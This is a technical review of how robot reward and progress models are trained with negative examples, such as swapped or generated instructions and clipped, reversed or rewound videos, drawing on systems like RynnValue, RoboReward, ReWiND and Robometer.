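Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give the swapped pair no progress value. Their model, *RynnValue*, was trained on about three million clips of robots and people to predict how many seconds separate an observation from the completion of the task. In 10% of training samples, they replace the instruction with one from another trajectory and train the model to write "no" both for whether the instruction matches and for whether the task succeeded. They switch off the loss on the time to completion for these samples, because the recorded endpoint does not apply to the new instruction. They keep the loss on the time between two frames, which does not depend on the instruction.

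When the trained model ranks trajectories, each trajectory's score is minus the predicted number of seconds remaining, but a "no match" answer replaces that score with −100. A matching attempt that ends with more than 100 predicted seconds remaining would therefore rank below a rejected mismatch. About 6% of the training frames are more than 100 seconds from completion.

Huang and colleagues also scored every instruction in a test set against every trajectory. RynnValue reached 0.79 on their normalised measure of the gap between matched and mismatched pairs, and the best competing model reached 0.67. It is harder to tell how much the swaps contributed. Removing all the language training lowered RynnValue's agreement with annotated rankings of good and bad attempts from 0.704 to 0.622, where 1 is perfect agreement, but this removed the video descriptions and success judgements as well as the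 "no match" answers.

### Swapped instructions that are still true

Pairing a trajectory with another instruction produces a false negative if the trajectory also fulfils that instruction. This can happen when the new instruction is a paraphrase or a more general version of the original, or when the robot did two things in one trajectory.

Suppose a dataset has 20 equally common instructions, one of which is "put the ball in the red box". Two of the other 19, "place the ball inside the red box" and "put the ball in a box", also fit a recording of that task. Swapping in a random other instruction therefore produces a false negative with probability $2/19$, or 10.5%. Suppose also that the experts use the red box for all three instructions. With one swap per positive, each of the three is then paired with these recordings as a negative $2/19$ as often as it is as a positive, so the ideal score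 for a ball in the red box is $1/(1+2/19)=0.90$ instead of 1. A ball in the blue box still scores 0, so success and failure remain easy to distinguish. With ten swaps per positive, the score for the red box would be 0.49, and a cut-off of one half would reject every success.

Real labels overlap more than this. LOReL checks only that the two instructions are not identical, and Nair and colleagues acknowledge that some of the resulting negatives are false. They list the 25 most common instructions for the real robot, which account for 1,128 labels. The list includes "open the left drawer" 140 times, "open left drawer" 101 times, the two matching phrases for the right drawer a total of 95 times, "open the drawer" 55 times and "open drawer" 31 times. If we draw negatives for "open the left drawer" from the rest of the list, at least 101 of the 988 candidates, or 10%, show the same task, worded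 differently. For "open the drawer", 367 of 1,073 candidates, or 34%, show a drawer opening. The density ratio predicts this bias against general instructions.

The simulated labels overlap in a different way. The program joined all the changes in an episode with "and", in random order. An episode with three changes fulfils 15 possible instructions (three single changes, six ordered pairs and six orderings of all three). Only the one used as its label counts as a match, and any of the other 14 can become a false negative if it occurs elsewhere in the dataset.

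LOReL worked despite this, and it handled new wordings fairly well. Success in simulation fell from 56% to 46% when volunteers rephrased the commands. This is probably partly because a frozen, pretrained language model encodes the instructions. It gives similar sentences similar encodings, so the classifier can't easily accept one and reject the other. When Nair and colleagues trained the same language network from scratch, success was 40% with the original commands and 21% with the volunteers' versions.

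One remedy is to discard swaps in which the two instructions have similar meanings. *TMR* (2023), a system that matches text to human motion, uses a language model to measure the similarity of two descriptions and leaves the pair out of the loss if it exceeds a threshold. In its data, for example, one description of a motion mentions a counterclockwise turn, while another description of the same motion mentions walking a quarter circle to the left. *TMR* does not treat the discarded pairs as positives, because the language model's similarity judgments may be wrong. *RzenEmbed* (2025), a general model for retrieving text and images, applies a similar threshold to the negatives in its contrastive loss.

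However, similar wording does not reliably indicate whether an instruction is true of a recording. A filter may discard "Put the ball in the blue box" because it differs from the red-box instruction by one word, even though it is false and more informative than almost any other swap. Comparing two sentences cannot reveal that the arm also closed a drawer on its way to the ball.

A program that knows which goals each outcome fulfils avoids both errors. Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020) built one into IMAGINE, an agent that they describe in *Language as a Cognitive Tool to Imagine Goals in Curiosity-Driven Exploration*. IMAGINE explores a simple two-dimensional world of animals, plants and furniture. At the end of each episode a simulated partner, which has access to the true state, names every goal in its vocabulary that the final state $s_T$ fulfils. If the agent ends up holding a red cat,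 the partner names "grasp red cat", "grasp any cat" and "grasp any red thing", among others, and all of these become positives. The negatives are

$$\mathcal{G}_{\text{known}} \setminus \mathcal{G}_{\text{SP}}(s_T),$$

the goals that the partner has named at some point in training but did not name for this state.

Any goal the partner doesn't name is therefore treated as a negative, which is safe only because the partner lists every goal the agent achieved. If the agent grasped a red object and the partner left out "grasp any red thing", that goal would become a false negative. Colas and colleagues withhold some goals for testing, but these cause no errors because the partner never names them, so they never enter the known set. The agents reached about 95% success on the training goals.

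In a more realistic version, the partner gives just one true and one false description per episode. Because the negative is explicit, the agent does not have to assume that descriptions the partner leaves out are false. Success on the withheld goals fell to about the level of agents that had complete descriptions but could not invent their own goals. That drop reflects the sparser feedback, so the experiment does not measure how much false negatives would reduce success. Outside simulation, a person or a program would have to check every known instruction against every recording to produce a complete list.

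### Mismatches visible in the first frame

Many swaps are so obviously false that the model can reject them before the robot moves. If the instruction is "open the drawer" and the first frame contains no drawer, nothing later in the recording matters. To see what this does to the reward, split the trajectory $\tau$ into its first frame $s_0$ and the remainder $\tau'$. The ideal logit for independent swaps then has two parts:

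$$\log\frac{p(\tau\mid c)}{p(\tau)}=\log\frac{p(s_0\mid c)}{p(s_0)}+\log\frac{p(\tau'\mid s_0,c)}{p(\tau'\mid s_0)} .$$

The first part measures how strongly the starting scene indicates the instruction, and the second measures how strongly the robot's behaviour indicates it once the scene is known. If every scene in the dataset comes with only one instruction, the second part is zero for every recording, so swapping instructions teaches the model nothing about behaviour.

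Suppose there are 1,000 equally common scenes, each with two instructions that no other scene shares. For a correct recording, the scene contributes $\log 1000=6.9$ to the logit and the behaviour contributes $\log 2=0.7$. If each swap draws from the 1,999 other instructions, only one of these belongs to the same scene, so a classifier that uses only the first frame would be wrong on one swap in 1,999. It would look almost perfect on a test made of random swaps but be useless as a reward. The objects named in a policy's instruction are normally present from the start, so the score would be the same whatever the policy did.

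A progress model must use the later frames to predict how far the recording has advanced, but it can still compare the instruction with the first frame alone. A model that does this would give the same reward for either box in the example of the table with the ball and two boxes.

LOReL's two experiments fit this account. Every simulated episode had the same drawer, faucet and mugs, so the model could not use the objects to tell which instruction matched an episode. It had to learn from behaviour, and reversed pairs added only one point. The real recordings came from many different scenes, and reversed pairs added 30 points. A reversed pair contains the same objects and instruction as the matching pair, so the model cannot separate the two by recognising objects. Nair and colleagues give much the same explanation, but they also point out that the real dataset was far smaller, with 1,600 episodes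 after filtering.

When Alakuijala and colleagues compared versions of their critic, standard measures of how well it matched captions to videos did little to show whether it could follow a task, because the model could do part of the matching by connecting objects in the caption to those in the scene. They therefore built 19 test cases, each with several videos that start from an identical scene but show the robot grasping a different object. The model passes a case only if the correct video gets the highest score. The best version passed 88.4% on average, and the same design without the ranking loss passed 80.0%. Both versions' negatives included failed attempts, so neither figure measures the effect of swapped instructions alone.

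A model trained with more varied negatives can still rely on recognizing the scene. Thiruvenkadam and colleagues attribute Robometer's early score of 0.5 on the cup-stacking task to cups that were already stacked when the attempt began, and write that the model "rewards the scene rather than the task". Robometer's training included swaps, reversed segments and real failures. This case shows that the other negatives did not prevent the error, but it does not show that the swaps caused it.

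*Goal Representations for Instruction Following* (2023) describes the same risk for contrastive batches. With ordinary shuffling, most examples in a batch come from different scenes, so the model would learn to distinguish tasks by the objects present. To counter this, half of each batch of 256 is filled with trajectories in their stored order, because the dataset keeps recordings from the same scene next to each other.

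Avoiding false negatives and avoiding this shortcut require opposite kinds of swap. Swaps from unrelated tasks are almost certain to be false, so they are convenient for testing. *ProgressCompass* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), for example, includes videos of an unrelated task among its tests. In training, however, these swaps are the easiest to reject from the first frame. RynnValue's swaps are probably mostly of this kind, because they come from ten datasets with 223,395 instructions between them. If the instructions within each dataset were equally common, only about one swap in 12,000 would return the original wording. Swaps from the same scene force the model to use the robot's behaviour, but they are much more likely to be true. At the table with two boxes, the same-scene swap "put the ball in a box" is true of every successful recording.

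## Near-miss negatives from altered instructions and shared scenes

A negative that the model already scores near zero has almost no effect on training. In a yes-or-no classifier, the gradient on the logit of a negative with output $D$ is $D$. Suppose the model is shown the ball landing in the red box, and outputs 0.001 for "open the drawer" and 0.8 for "put the ball in the blue box". The gradient from the blue-box instruction is then 800 times as large as the gradient from the drawer instruction.

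The blue-box instruction is a hard negative because it differs from the true instruction only in the place, so the model has to check where the ball landed. Other edits test whether the model checks the object ("put the cube in the red box"), the colour ("put the green ball in the red box") or the relation ("put the ball next to the red box"). An edit only works this way if the model can't rule out the new instruction from the first frame. For example, the cube has to be on the table.

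### Giving similar negatives more weight

One way to get hard negatives is to look for them among the swaps already in the dataset. Robinson, Chuang and colleagues (2020), in *Contrastive Learning with Hard Negative Samples*, proposed a general method for contrastive losses. A network $f$ turns each item into a vector, and the inner product of two vectors measures how similar the network currently finds the items. For an item $x$, the method replaces the ordinary distribution of negatives, $p$, with

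$$q_\beta(x^-)\;\propto\; e^{\beta f(x)^\top f(x^-)}\,p(x^-).$$

The number $\beta\ge 0$ controls how hard the negatives are. At $\beta=0$ every candidate keeps its usual weight, and a larger $\beta$ shifts weight toward the candidates most similar to $x$. Robinson and colleagues still draw the negatives at random and apply the weights inside the loss, so the method adds almost no computation.

The candidates most similar to $x$ are risky to use as negatives because they are often true matches. Suppose $x$ is the red-box recording and there are 100 candidate instructions. Ninety-eight are unrelated and have similarity 0, "put the ball in the blue box" has similarity 2, and the paraphrase "place the ball inside the red box" has similarity 3. The table shows how the weight is divided.

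| $\beta$ | 98 unrelated instructions | Near miss (blue box) | Paraphrase (a false negative) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | 1% | 1% |
| 1 | 78% | 6% | 16% |
| 2 | 18% | 10% | 73% |
| 3 | 1% | 5% | 94% |

A moderate $\beta$ gives the near miss more weight, but the paraphrase gains faster and eventually takes almost everything.

Robinson and colleagues therefore subtract an estimate of what the true matches contribute. Without labels, they approximate the matches with altered copies of the same image, so the correction removes only some of the false negatives. In their image experiments, a larger $\beta$ did not always help. When they used labels to supply real matching pairs, performance rose with $\beta$ until it levelled off, which suggests that false negatives had limited the benefit of a larger $\beta$. The method still helped at moderate settings. On the image dataset STL10, it improved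 accuracy by 7.3 percentage points over the standard method and needed only 60 passes through the data to match the standard method's performance after 400. On CIFAR10, another image dataset, the gain disappeared when each image had many negatives.

If a reward model hasn't yet learned to tell the boxes apart, its similarity scores can't show whether the near miss or the paraphrase is false.

### Drawing negatives from the same scene

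The scene also helps predict which negatives will be hard. GRIF, the system in *Goal Representations for Instruction Following*, trains a policy rather than a reward model, but part of its training involves the same matching problem. One network encodes the instruction, another encodes images of the trajectory's start and end, and a contrastive loss trains them to produce similar encodings when the instruction and trajectory match. The labelled data are 7,000 trajectories from toy kitchens, sinks and tabletops.

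*Goal Representations for Instruction Following* (GRIF) reports that when negatives came from the whole dataset, the encodings often matched instructions to scenes and ignored the task. GRIF therefore takes up to half of its negatives from the same scene, so the negatives for "put the mushroom in the metal pot" can include a recording from the same kitchen in which the robot moves a spoon to a towel.

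The finished policy had an average success rate of 81% across 15 instructions that were not in its training data. The best alternative averaged 45%, and its failures often involved reaching for the wrong object or putting it in the wrong place. But GRIF also started from the pretrained model CLIP and used a different loss from the alternatives. None of its ablations changes the sampling alone, so we don't know how much of the improvement came from same-scene negatives.

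Reading the dataset in stored order may also produce false negatives. If an operator recorded the same task several times in a row, the batch will contain several correct matches for one instruction, but the loss treats all but one as negatives. Same-scene sampling also depends on what people recorded. If nobody put the ball in the blue box or labelled a recording that way, the sampler cannot draw the blue-box instruction.

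### How RoboReward writes the missing instructions

Lee and colleagues generate near-miss instructions with language models. They take successful recordings from Open X-Embodiment, up to 1,200 from each of its source datasets, and keep each video fixed while changing the instruction. A small language model first corrects the spelling and grammar of the original instruction. The rest of the process has four steps:

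1. GPT-5 mini, a vision-language model, receives one frame per second and the original instruction. It describes the scene, the robot's movements and the final state.
2. GPT-5 mini uses this description to plan four alternative instructions that the same video would fulfil to different degrees, one for each score from 1 to 4.
3. Qwen3, a language model with four billion parameters, writes the four commands one at a time, starting with the lowest score.
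4. GPT-5 mini checks the commands and their scores against the video. If it rejects them, the process generates new ones.

The scores follow a fixed rubric, which considers only the final state:

| Score | Final state |
|---|---|
| 5 | Meets every requirement |
| 4 | Misses one minor requirement |
| 3 | Shows good progress but violates a major requirement, or more than one |
| 2 | Shows a small, insufficient change toward the goal |
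| 1 | Shows no change relevant to the goal |

In one example, the robot puts a pepper in a pot on the stove. The video gets partial credit for an instruction to place the pepper in the shelf, because the robot did move the pepper. It gets a 1 for "clean the pot on the stove".

The planning prompt addresses several problems with random swaps. The new instructions may mention only visible objects, so the model can't reject them just because an object is missing from the scene. They must not already be satisfied at the start. They also must not follow from the original instruction, which rules out false negatives such as "put the pepper in a container".

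The prompts are weaker on wrong objects. Instructions with scores of 3 and 4 must keep the original's main object, so only lower-scoring instructions can name a different one. Even at those scores, the checker's rubric lists handling the wrong object as an example of a 1, but another rule requires it to reject any instruction whose main object doesn't match the video. If GPT-5 mini follows that rule strictly, few instructions such as "put the tomato in the pot" will survive. Liang and colleagues did find that RoboReward gives credit for handling the wrong object.

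Robometer, their own model, has a similar weakness. *CriticHack* (2026) used it to rescore 3,584 attempts to open a particular drawer, changing only the instruction. Every score fell close to zero when the instruction was "pick up the cup", which is unrelated to the drawer. When the instruction named the other drawer, scores did not fall for attempts that had opened the original one. *CriticHack* concludes that the model needs training examples of the same action on a different object.

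RoboReward adds a second kind of synthetic negative by clipping each successful video at an early, middle and late point while keeping its original instruction. The same checker verifies the scores. The training set has 45,072 examples, including 7,337 episodes from RoboArena, a collection of real policy attempts that people scored for progress. Lee and colleagues used it to train two models, with four and eight billion parameters.

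They chose five levels over a yes-or-no label after an experiment on three simulated tasks. Policies trained with a learned progress reward did nearly as well as those trained with the true reward, while those trained with a learned success-or-failure reward did much worse. Near misses therefore get graded labels, such as a 4 for an attempt that was almost right.

### What the ablation measures

Lee and colleagues tested the 4B model on 2,831 held-out examples and measured the mean absolute error, the average distance between the predicted and correct scores. The last row of the table shows the error of the model before any of this training.

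| Training data for the 4B model | Overall error | Error on RoboArena |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| Without clipped videos | 1.075 | 0.813 |
| Without any synthetic negatives | 1.450 | 0.797 |
| None (original Qwen3-VL 4B) | 1.032 | 0.929 |

Synthetic negatives change the overall error a lot but barely change the error on real policy attempts. Much of this contrast probably comes from how the benchmark was built. The overall figure averages over 23 subsets, and RoboArena is only one of them, although it supplies more than a third of the episodes. The other 22 come from Open X-Embodiment, where Lee and colleagues treat every original recording as a success. All the lower scores in those subsets therefore belong to examples from the same pipeline that produced the training negatives.

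Human annotators checked every test label and discarded the wrong ones, so the remaining labels are probably correct, although the annotators saw GPT-5 mini's reasoning beside each label, which may have made them more willing to accept it. But checking the labels doesn't change the kinds of mistakes shown in the test examples. A model trained on the pipeline's near misses has already been trained on the kind of example that makes up most of the benchmark.

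Training without synthetic negatives raised the overall error from 1.032 to 1.450. Without them, all of the thousands of Open X-Embodiment videos in the training set had a score of 5, and only RoboArena contained failures. The model could therefore lower its training loss by learning that everything outside RoboArena succeeds. Synthetic negatives may also help by preventing the model from learning this shortcut.

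The RoboArena results barely change because all three training sets contain RoboArena's real, human-scored attempts. When the model already has real failures from the same robot platform, synthetic ones seem to add nothing. This ablation doesn't test the more important case, a robot for which no real failures are available.

### Results on a real robot and on altered instructions

The reinforcement learning experiment comes closer to that case. Lee and colleagues used the 8B reward model to train a WidowX arm on two tasks the model had not seen. The model's training data for this arm came from successful demonstrations and the synthetic negatives made from them. The table gives success rates over 20 trials.

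| Reward used in training | Move a toy monkey onto a towel | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Human judgement | 75% | 90% |

The improvement over the starting policy is too large to be luck. The gap to human rewards is less certain, since on the drawer task it is two trials out of 20. The experiment also doesn't include a policy trained with a version of RoboReward without the near misses, so it shows that the whole method can work but not which part was responsible.

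We also cannot safely infer the near misses' effect on policies from the error figures. Lee and colleagues found a correlation of 0.83 between a reward model's accuracy and the resulting policy's success in simulation. But across 15 combinations of reward and task, Thiruvenkadam and colleagues found a correlation of at most 0.40 between offline scores and success on a real robot.

*RoboValue* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from another group, directly tests whether RoboReward's scores distinguish true instructions from altered ones. It uses successful recordings of 35 two-armed tasks and changes the object, action, placement or constraint in each instruction. A model wins a comparison if its score rises more from the start to the end of the video under the true instruction than under the altered one. The table shows the percentage of wins, with ties in brackets, and includes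 RynnValue, the model trained on ordinary instruction swaps.

| What changed | RoboReward 4B | RoboReward 8B | RynnValue 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 40 (55) | 36 (50) | 79 (0) |
| Action | 31 (55) | 42 (44) | 93 (0) |
| Placement | 33 (56) | 47 (42) | 87 (0) |
| Constraint | 25 (59) | 63 (28) | 76 (0) |
| True instruction beats all four | 9 | 13 | 56 |

RoboReward's results look worse than they are because it gives only whole-number scores and ties count against it. With ties excluded, the true instruction scored higher in about 60% to 90% of comparisons. Still, a tie means the model scored the wrong goal as high as the right one, so training a policy on that score would not favor the right goal.

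RynnValue's lead shows that a model can learn many of these distinctions without purpose-written near misses. The comparison doesn't establish that swaps are better, because RynnValue had far more training data and its scores aren't limited to whole numbers.

### When the wording gives the answer away

Generated instructions also create a shortcut that random swaps don't have. The ideal logit splits into one part that depends only on the instruction and another that depends on the behaviour:

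$$\log\frac{p_+(c,\tau)}{p_-(c,\tau)}=\log\frac{p_+(c)}{p_-(c)}+\log\frac{p_+(\tau\mid c)}{p_-(\tau\mid c)} .$$

With random swaps, the false instructions come from the same collection as the true ones. Each instruction is equally common among the positives and the negatives, so the first part is zero and a classifier can't tell them apart by wording alone. If a language model writes the negatives while people write the positives, the two sets may differ in length, vocabulary or plausibility. In the extreme case, no generated instruction appears as a positive, and a classifier can reject all of them without watching the video.

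Image-caption matching tests show how strong such cues can be. In *A Good CREPE needs more than just Sugar*, Udandarao, Cherti and colleagues (2025) examined 17 benchmarks in which a model must usually tell a true caption from an altered one. They gave language models the captions without the images and chose the caption to which the model assigned the higher probability. On the benchmark SugarCrepe, where guessing gives 50%, their best text-only method scored 82.4%, while CLIP, which also used the images, scored 72.9%.

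One simple cue is length. An altered caption that mentions an extra object is longer, and longer texts have a lower total probability. Using total probability alone, the language model LLaMA identified the true caption in 92% of these cases. Other altered captions are absurd, such as one that has the park playing in the boy. Udandarao and colleagues trace the problem to the pairing of real captions with synthetic altered ones.

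Filtering out the obvious cases has limited benefit. SugarCrepe used language models to remove negatives that were easy to spot. The model used as the filter scored only 52.7% on the filtered set, but two closely related models scored about 68% and a different one scored 79.5%. *Whispers from the Neighbors* (2026) found that GPT-2, an older language model, scored 97–98% on another benchmark's shuffled captions but only 44.4% on SugarCrepe. A low score from one text-only model therefore doesn't prove that the wording is free of cues.

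The same problem occurs with video. *Decoupling Perception from Reasoning for Hallucination-Resistant Video Understanding* (2025) warns that generated captions can consistently favor certain words, which a model may rely on instead of the video. Its remedy is to find the words that are unusually common in true or false captions, remove the 2% of captions that depend on them most, and repeat this 15 times. If each round removes 2% of what remains, about a quarter of the captions are removed in total. Because the filter is based on words, it may miss sentence structures that also reveal whether a caption is true.

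RoboReward's instructions could have this problem too. Its top-scoring examples use instructions from the original datasets, while Qwen3 writes the lower-scoring alternatives. As precautions, Lee and colleagues also have Qwen3 clean up the original instructions and require the planner to match their style. But the command-writing prompt calls for something "stricter or different", and a stricter instruction tends to be longer. An extra condition at the end of an instruction might therefore reveal that the example's score is 4.

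This may partly explain why clipping helped so much. Without clipped videos, every original instruction from Open X-Embodiment has a score of 5 and every generated one has a lower score, so a model could tell whether the attempt succeeded by recognizing which instructions were generated. Clipping makes that cue unreliable by pairing original instructions with unfinished attempts. Reliance on this cue would also explain why the model trained without clipped videos did slightly worse overall than the original Qwen3-VL, at 1.075 against 1.032. A simpler explanation is that the test contains clipped videos and this model had never trained on any. Testing how well the model predicts scores when the video is replaced with blank frames would help distinguish between the two explanations.

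A reward model that relies on a wording cue gives the policy a poor signal in reinforcement learning, because the instruction is fixed and the cue is the same for every attempt. If a user's plain "put the ball in the red box" resembles the instructions that always scored 5, the model may score a dropped ball as highly as a successful placement.

The most reliable way to remove the cue is to use each instruction as both a positive and a negative. This is possible when the dataset has two recordings from the same scene, one with the ball going into the red box and the other with it going into the blue box. Pairing both recordings with both instructions gives two positives and two negatives. Each instruction is correct for one recording and incorrect for the other, so the label can't be predicted from the instruction alone. If the starting positions match, it can't be predicted from the first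 frame either. Udandarao and colleagues recommend a similar arrangement for benchmarks, in which a model has to match several images and captions at once. This approach requires a second recording, which generating instructions was meant to avoid.

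## Negatives from cutting, reversing and rewinding successful recordings

One successful recording can supply both a positive and a negative for the same instruction if we edit the video. Clipping stops the recording early, and rewinding plays it forward to some point and then backward. Reversal plays it from end to start, or swaps the first and last images if the model takes only those two.

Cutting, reversing or rewinding a recording leaves the instruction, objects and camera unchanged, so the model has to distinguish finished tasks from unfinished ones, or movement toward the goal from movement away from it. Instruction swaps mostly teach the model which task a video shows, so the two kinds of negatives work well together, as swaps and reversed pairs did for LOReL on the real robot.

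### Clipping

*PixL2R* (2020), an early reward model of this kind, trained on partial trajectories, or clips, because a reward model has to score unfinished attempts while the policy is learning. Very short clips had targets near 0 on a scale from −1 to 1, so they counted as weak evidence rather than failures. The clips made training harder. In preliminary experiments, a model trained only on complete trajectories made smaller errors on new complete trajectories than one trained on both kinds. Later methods, including that of Lee and colleagues, instead give clips a low score.

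Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026), in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, use clips without training a reward model. Their method, Demo2Reward, searches for a better prompt for a frozen vision-language model, which takes five frames of an attempt and an instruction, and outputs 1 for success or 0 otherwise. With a plain task description, the model often output 1 too early, for instance when the robot had only picked up the object. In one simulated task, a policy trained on these outputs collected more and more reward without ever putting the nut on the peg.

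The search needs three to ten demonstrations with a success label on every frame. Each demonstration of $T$ frames yields $T$ clips, all starting at the first frame, and each clip takes the label of its last frame. A second vision-language model reads the current instruction, its error rates and five misjudged clips, and proposes a new instruction. The method keeps the proposal if it raises

$$\text{TNR} + 0.01\,\text{TPR},$$

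where TNR is the share of unfinished clips that the frozen model rejects and TPR is the share of finished clips that it accepts.

Gumbsch and colleagues chose the small weight because they considered false positives the greater danger, but it lets a useless prompt score higher than a good one. A prompt that always produces the answer 0 scores 1.00 out of a possible 1.01, while a prompt that accepts every finished clip and wrongly accepts 2% of the unfinished ones scores 0.98 + 0.01 = 0.99. Training on successes alone has the reverse problem, since a constant 1 is then optimal. Gumbsch and colleagues warn that a search rarely recovers once it finds an always-zero prompt, so they run ten searches from different starting points, using two models to write the proposals, and keep the best result.

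The table shows how often the frozen model answered 1 before and after the search.

| Task | Unfinished clips accepted | Finished clips accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up and place a can | 26.1% → 0% | 100% → 68.8% |
| Put a nut on a peg | 5.3% → 0% | 0.6% → 14.9% |
| Pull a box with a stick | 0% → 0% | 0% → 41.3% |
| Fit a square nut | 1.4% → 0% | 33.3% → 6.7% |

The false positives disappeared, but the model still missed between 31% and 93% of the successes, and the prompt search made it miss many more on the square nut task. These figures probably overstate the model's accuracy, because they come from the same demonstrations that were used to select the prompts. Policies still generally learned better from the new prompts. On a real robot arm that had to put a lid on a pot, the optimised prompt gave a success rate about 20% higher than the original prompt after around 100 episodes, and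 about the same as a hand-written success check. This fits the earlier evidence that missed successes do less damage than false positives.

Some of the winning instructions include conditions that aren't part of the task. The task "grasp the cover and close the box with it" doesn't involve lifting the box, yet two of the three instructions found for it require the box to be off the table. All the negatives here are earlier moments of successful demonstrations, so the search can pick an instruction based on anything that separates late frames from early ones, whether or not it is part of the task. Policies trained with the three instructions reached similar success rates, so the mistake didn't visibly hurt performance in this case.

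### How ReWiND rewinds a recording

The loss given earlier for ReWiND, the progress model of Zhang and colleagues, uses a target of $t/T$ for matching recordings and 0 for unrelated ones. It includes no target for failed attempts at the right task, which are most of what a learning policy produces.

To imitate such failures, the method picks a random split point $i$ and a random number $k$ of frames to rewind. The edited video is $o_1,\dots,o_i,o_{i-1},\dots,o_{i-k}$, and the frames after $i$ go unused. The loss for this video is

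$$\sum_{t=1}^{i}\Big(R_\theta(o_{1:t},c)-\frac{t}{T}\Big)^2+\sum_{t=1}^{k}\Big(R_\theta\big([o_{1:i},\,o_{i-1:i-t}],c\big)-\frac{i-t}{T}\Big)^2 .$$

The first sum covers the forward part, with its usual targets. The second covers the rewound part, where the target falls by $1/T$ with each frame. With $T=10$, $i=6$ and $k=3$, the edited video has nine frames:

| Position in edited video | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
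|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original frame | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Target | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

A model that has learned to count frames would predict 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 for the last three positions, where the targets are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, giving a total squared error of 0.04 + 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.56. A model that judges from each picture how far along the task is would make no error, because every picture keeps the target it had in the original recording. Rewinding breaks the link between target and elapsed time, which is perfect in an ordinary successful recording, without adding any new pictures.

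The direction of movement can also have its own label. *Event2Reward* (2026) turns a successful recording into three sequences that end in the same frame, with progress rising in one, stable in another and falling in the third. The sequences share a progress target but have different trend labels, so the model has to use earlier frames to tell them apart.

During ReWiND's training, each video has an 80% chance of being rewound and, independently, a 20% chance of getting an unrelated instruction and a target of zero. In a tenth of the rewound videos, only the last three frames go backward, which imitates an attempt that nearly succeeds. Zhang and colleagues chose these percentages in small early experiments and did not tune them extensively.

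### Why only the first frame has a position marker

ReWiND's network is a transformer, which usually receives the order of its inputs through a position marker added to each one. Some information about order is necessary, since "push" and "pull" can involve the same pictures in opposite orders. But ReWiND reduces every video to 16 frames, so in a recording without rewinding, frame 8 always has the target 0.5. If every frame had a marker, the network could predict this target from the marker without using the picture. With a marker on the first frame only, the model can still compare later pictures with the starting scene.

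This makes counting harder but not impossible, because the prediction at frame $t$ uses only the frames up to $t$, and a network could in principle count them. Rewinding is a useful second safeguard because it makes the count a poor predictor.

The two safeguards overlap only partly. When Zhang and colleagues put markers on all frames and kept the rewinding, the model tracked successful demonstrations of new tasks better but ranked real attempts less accurately. They think it had learned to predict rising rewards regardless of the input.

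### What the ablation measured

For the ranking test, Zhang and colleagues trained policies on 17 Meta-World tasks that were not in the reward model's training data. They saved two failed, two nearly successful and two successful attempts for each task, and measured how well the model's scores ranked the three groups. The table gives rank correlations, where 1 is perfect agreement. For demonstrations, the correlation is between the score and time.

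| Version of ReWiND | Training demonstrations | Demonstrations of new tasks | Ranking of policy attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| Without rewinding | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| Markers on every frame | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| Without reworded instructions | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.62 |

A reward that only tracked elapsed time would also score 1.00 on successful demonstrations, so the first column can't show the problem that rewinding is meant to solve, which appears on failed attempts. Swapping two neighbouring groups in a ranking of three lowers a task's correlation from 1 to 0.5, so a drop from 0.82 to 0.56 is about what we would see if this mistake appeared in nine more of the 17 tasks. The measurement is rough, with two videos per group, but the difference is large.

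Leaving out the reworded instructions, which a language model had written to add variety, lowered the ranking score almost as much as leaving out rewinding.

Results for a competing model, Video-Language Critic, show the limits of training on successes alone even more clearly. Zhang and colleagues trained it on the same successful Meta-World demonstrations, without the failed attempts that its original training could include. Its scores had a correlation of 0.62 with time on demonstrations of new tasks, but −0.18 with the correct order of the policy attempts.

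### Results for policies

Zhang and colleagues then used the full reward to train policies on eight new Meta-World tasks, starting from a policy pre-trained on 20 others. After 100,000 steps, the policies reached 79% success, averaged over the middle half of the results, while the best alternative reached about 40%. On a pair of inexpensive real arms, an hour of training raised average success over five tasks from 12% to 68%. The same amount of training with Video-Language Critic raised it from 8% to 10%.

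These policies also received a bonus for true success, worth 200 points in the simulator and 125 on the real arms, where a person judged success. The learned reward is about 1 per step at most. With the discount factor of 0.99 that Zhang and colleagues used in Meta-World pre-training, a score of 1 at every step forever would be worth $1/(1-0.99)=100$. A policy would therefore gain more by finishing the task than by hovering near the goal, even if the reward model scored hovering far too highly. Zhang and colleagues considered detecting success with a threshold on the model's score, but rejected this because the range of scores varied between new tasks.

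The learned reward was still essential, since policies trained on the bonus alone had almost no success in Meta-World. We don't know how much of the gain came from rewinding, because the ablation measured only the reward's scores and did not train policies with a reward learned without rewinding.

### Rewinding in a larger model

Robometer, the general-purpose model of Liang and colleagues, compares a forward clip with an edited version of the same clip, which either plays to the end and then partly back, or runs backward throughout. The model has to choose the forward clip, and its progress targets fall over the reversed frames. Both videos have eight frames, so the model cannot choose by length.

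Removing rewinding hurt Robometer more than removing any other kind of comparison. On recordings from new scenes, agreement with the correct order of failed, mediocre and successful attempts fell from 0.643 to 0.480 without rewinding. It fell only to 0.560 without comparisons between different tasks, and 0.585 without comparisons between better and worse attempts at the same task. Removing rewinding also reduced the average difference in final score between successes and failures from 0.320 to 0.150.

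Edited successes mattered more than real failures. One likely reason is that most of the failures had no progress label for each frame, so Liang and colleagues used them only in comparisons. Rewound videos would then be the main examples in which progress falls from one frame to the next.

### Recordings that continue after success

Cutting, reversing and rewinding all assume that a successful recording ends when the task does. Suppose the ball lands in the red box at frame 80 of 100, and the arm then returns to its resting position. A clip that stops at frame 90 shows a completed task, but training treats it as unfinished, which makes it a false negative. Rewinding causes a similar error. If the last 15 frames play backward, the progress target falls from 1.00 to 0.85 while the ball stays in the box.

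Liang and colleagues found that most operators in their data stopped recording only after the robot had partly or fully returned to its resting position. For each source, they viewed ten recordings and set a single cut-off, which took about two minutes. The cut-offs range from 70% to 100% of the recording's length, and many are at 95%. Frames after the cut-off count as complete.

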